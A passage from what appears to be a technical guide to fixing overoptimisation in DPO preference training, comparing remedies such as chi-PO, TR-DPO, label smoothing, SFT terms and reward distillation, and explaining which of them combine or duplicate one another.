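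| Answers drift towards a known bias, such as length | Rebalancing the pairs | Reward models that differ in that bias |
| KL stays low and quality levels off | A smaller beta | TR-DPO, compared at equal KL |

The first row starts with an earlier checkpoint because saved checkpoints require no new training. Label smoothing comes before distillation because it needs no reward model. Distillation is worth the extra work when some preference pairs are much clearer than others.

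A drop in the log-probability of the chosen responses needs fixing only if the model's samples also get worse. In that case, the SFT term should use whichever answers are better as targets, the chosen responses or the reference model's own.

Poor coverage is the hardest problem to fix with a loss function. The most direct remedy is to leave strictly offline training for one round, sample new pairs from the current policy, have them judged, and add them to the dataset. If new labels cannot be collected and other models wrote the existing pairs, the alternative to chi-PO is an ensemble of policies such as PEPO.

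The developer should change one thing at a time and keep the tuned DPO run as the baseline. A method that beats the baseline only at the baseline's beta may just have changed how far the policy drifts. A method is worth adopting if it still beats the baseline with its own best beta, on new prompts and with more than one seed.

### Which remedies combine

Checkpoint selection can be combined with every other remedy, since none of them guarantees that the last checkpoint is the best. IS-DPO's weights have a similar effect to early stopping, so using both may add little.

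An SFT term keeps chosen responses from becoming very unlikely, while chi-PO limits how much probability shifts onto very rare responses. Both restrain the model, so combining them will probably require a smaller beta than using chi-PO alone.

Distillation can also use chi-PO's implicit reward in place of DPO's. The reward model then sets a finite target for each pair, and the chi-squared penalty limits how far the policy can move to reach it. In the four-response example, distilling the wrong reward function over all possible pairs at a beta of 0.1 gives a true quality of 0.03 with DPO's implicit reward and 0.36 with chi-PO's. This calculation shows only that the two parts are compatible, and the combination still needs to be tested in an experiment.

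Some remedies duplicate each other. An SFT term on the reference model's samples is the same as the forward-KL penalty in pessimistic distillation, so using both only adds their weights. Label smoothing and distillation both replace hard labels with finite targets. DPO-Positive and an SFT term both keep the chosen response likely. In each case, a developer should tune one method before adding the other.

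Using chi-PO also has nearly the same effect as raising beta in DPO while the policy stays close to the reference model. If the best DPO checkpoint has a low KL and few unusual responses, switching to chi-PO is unlikely to help much.

TR-DPO updates the reference model during training, so it conflicts with remedies that rely on a fixed one, such as chi-PO and forward-KL penalties. A developer who combines them should measure the penalty against the original reference model and update only the copy in the preference loss. This requires keeping an extra model in memory or storing the original model's log-probabilities before training.
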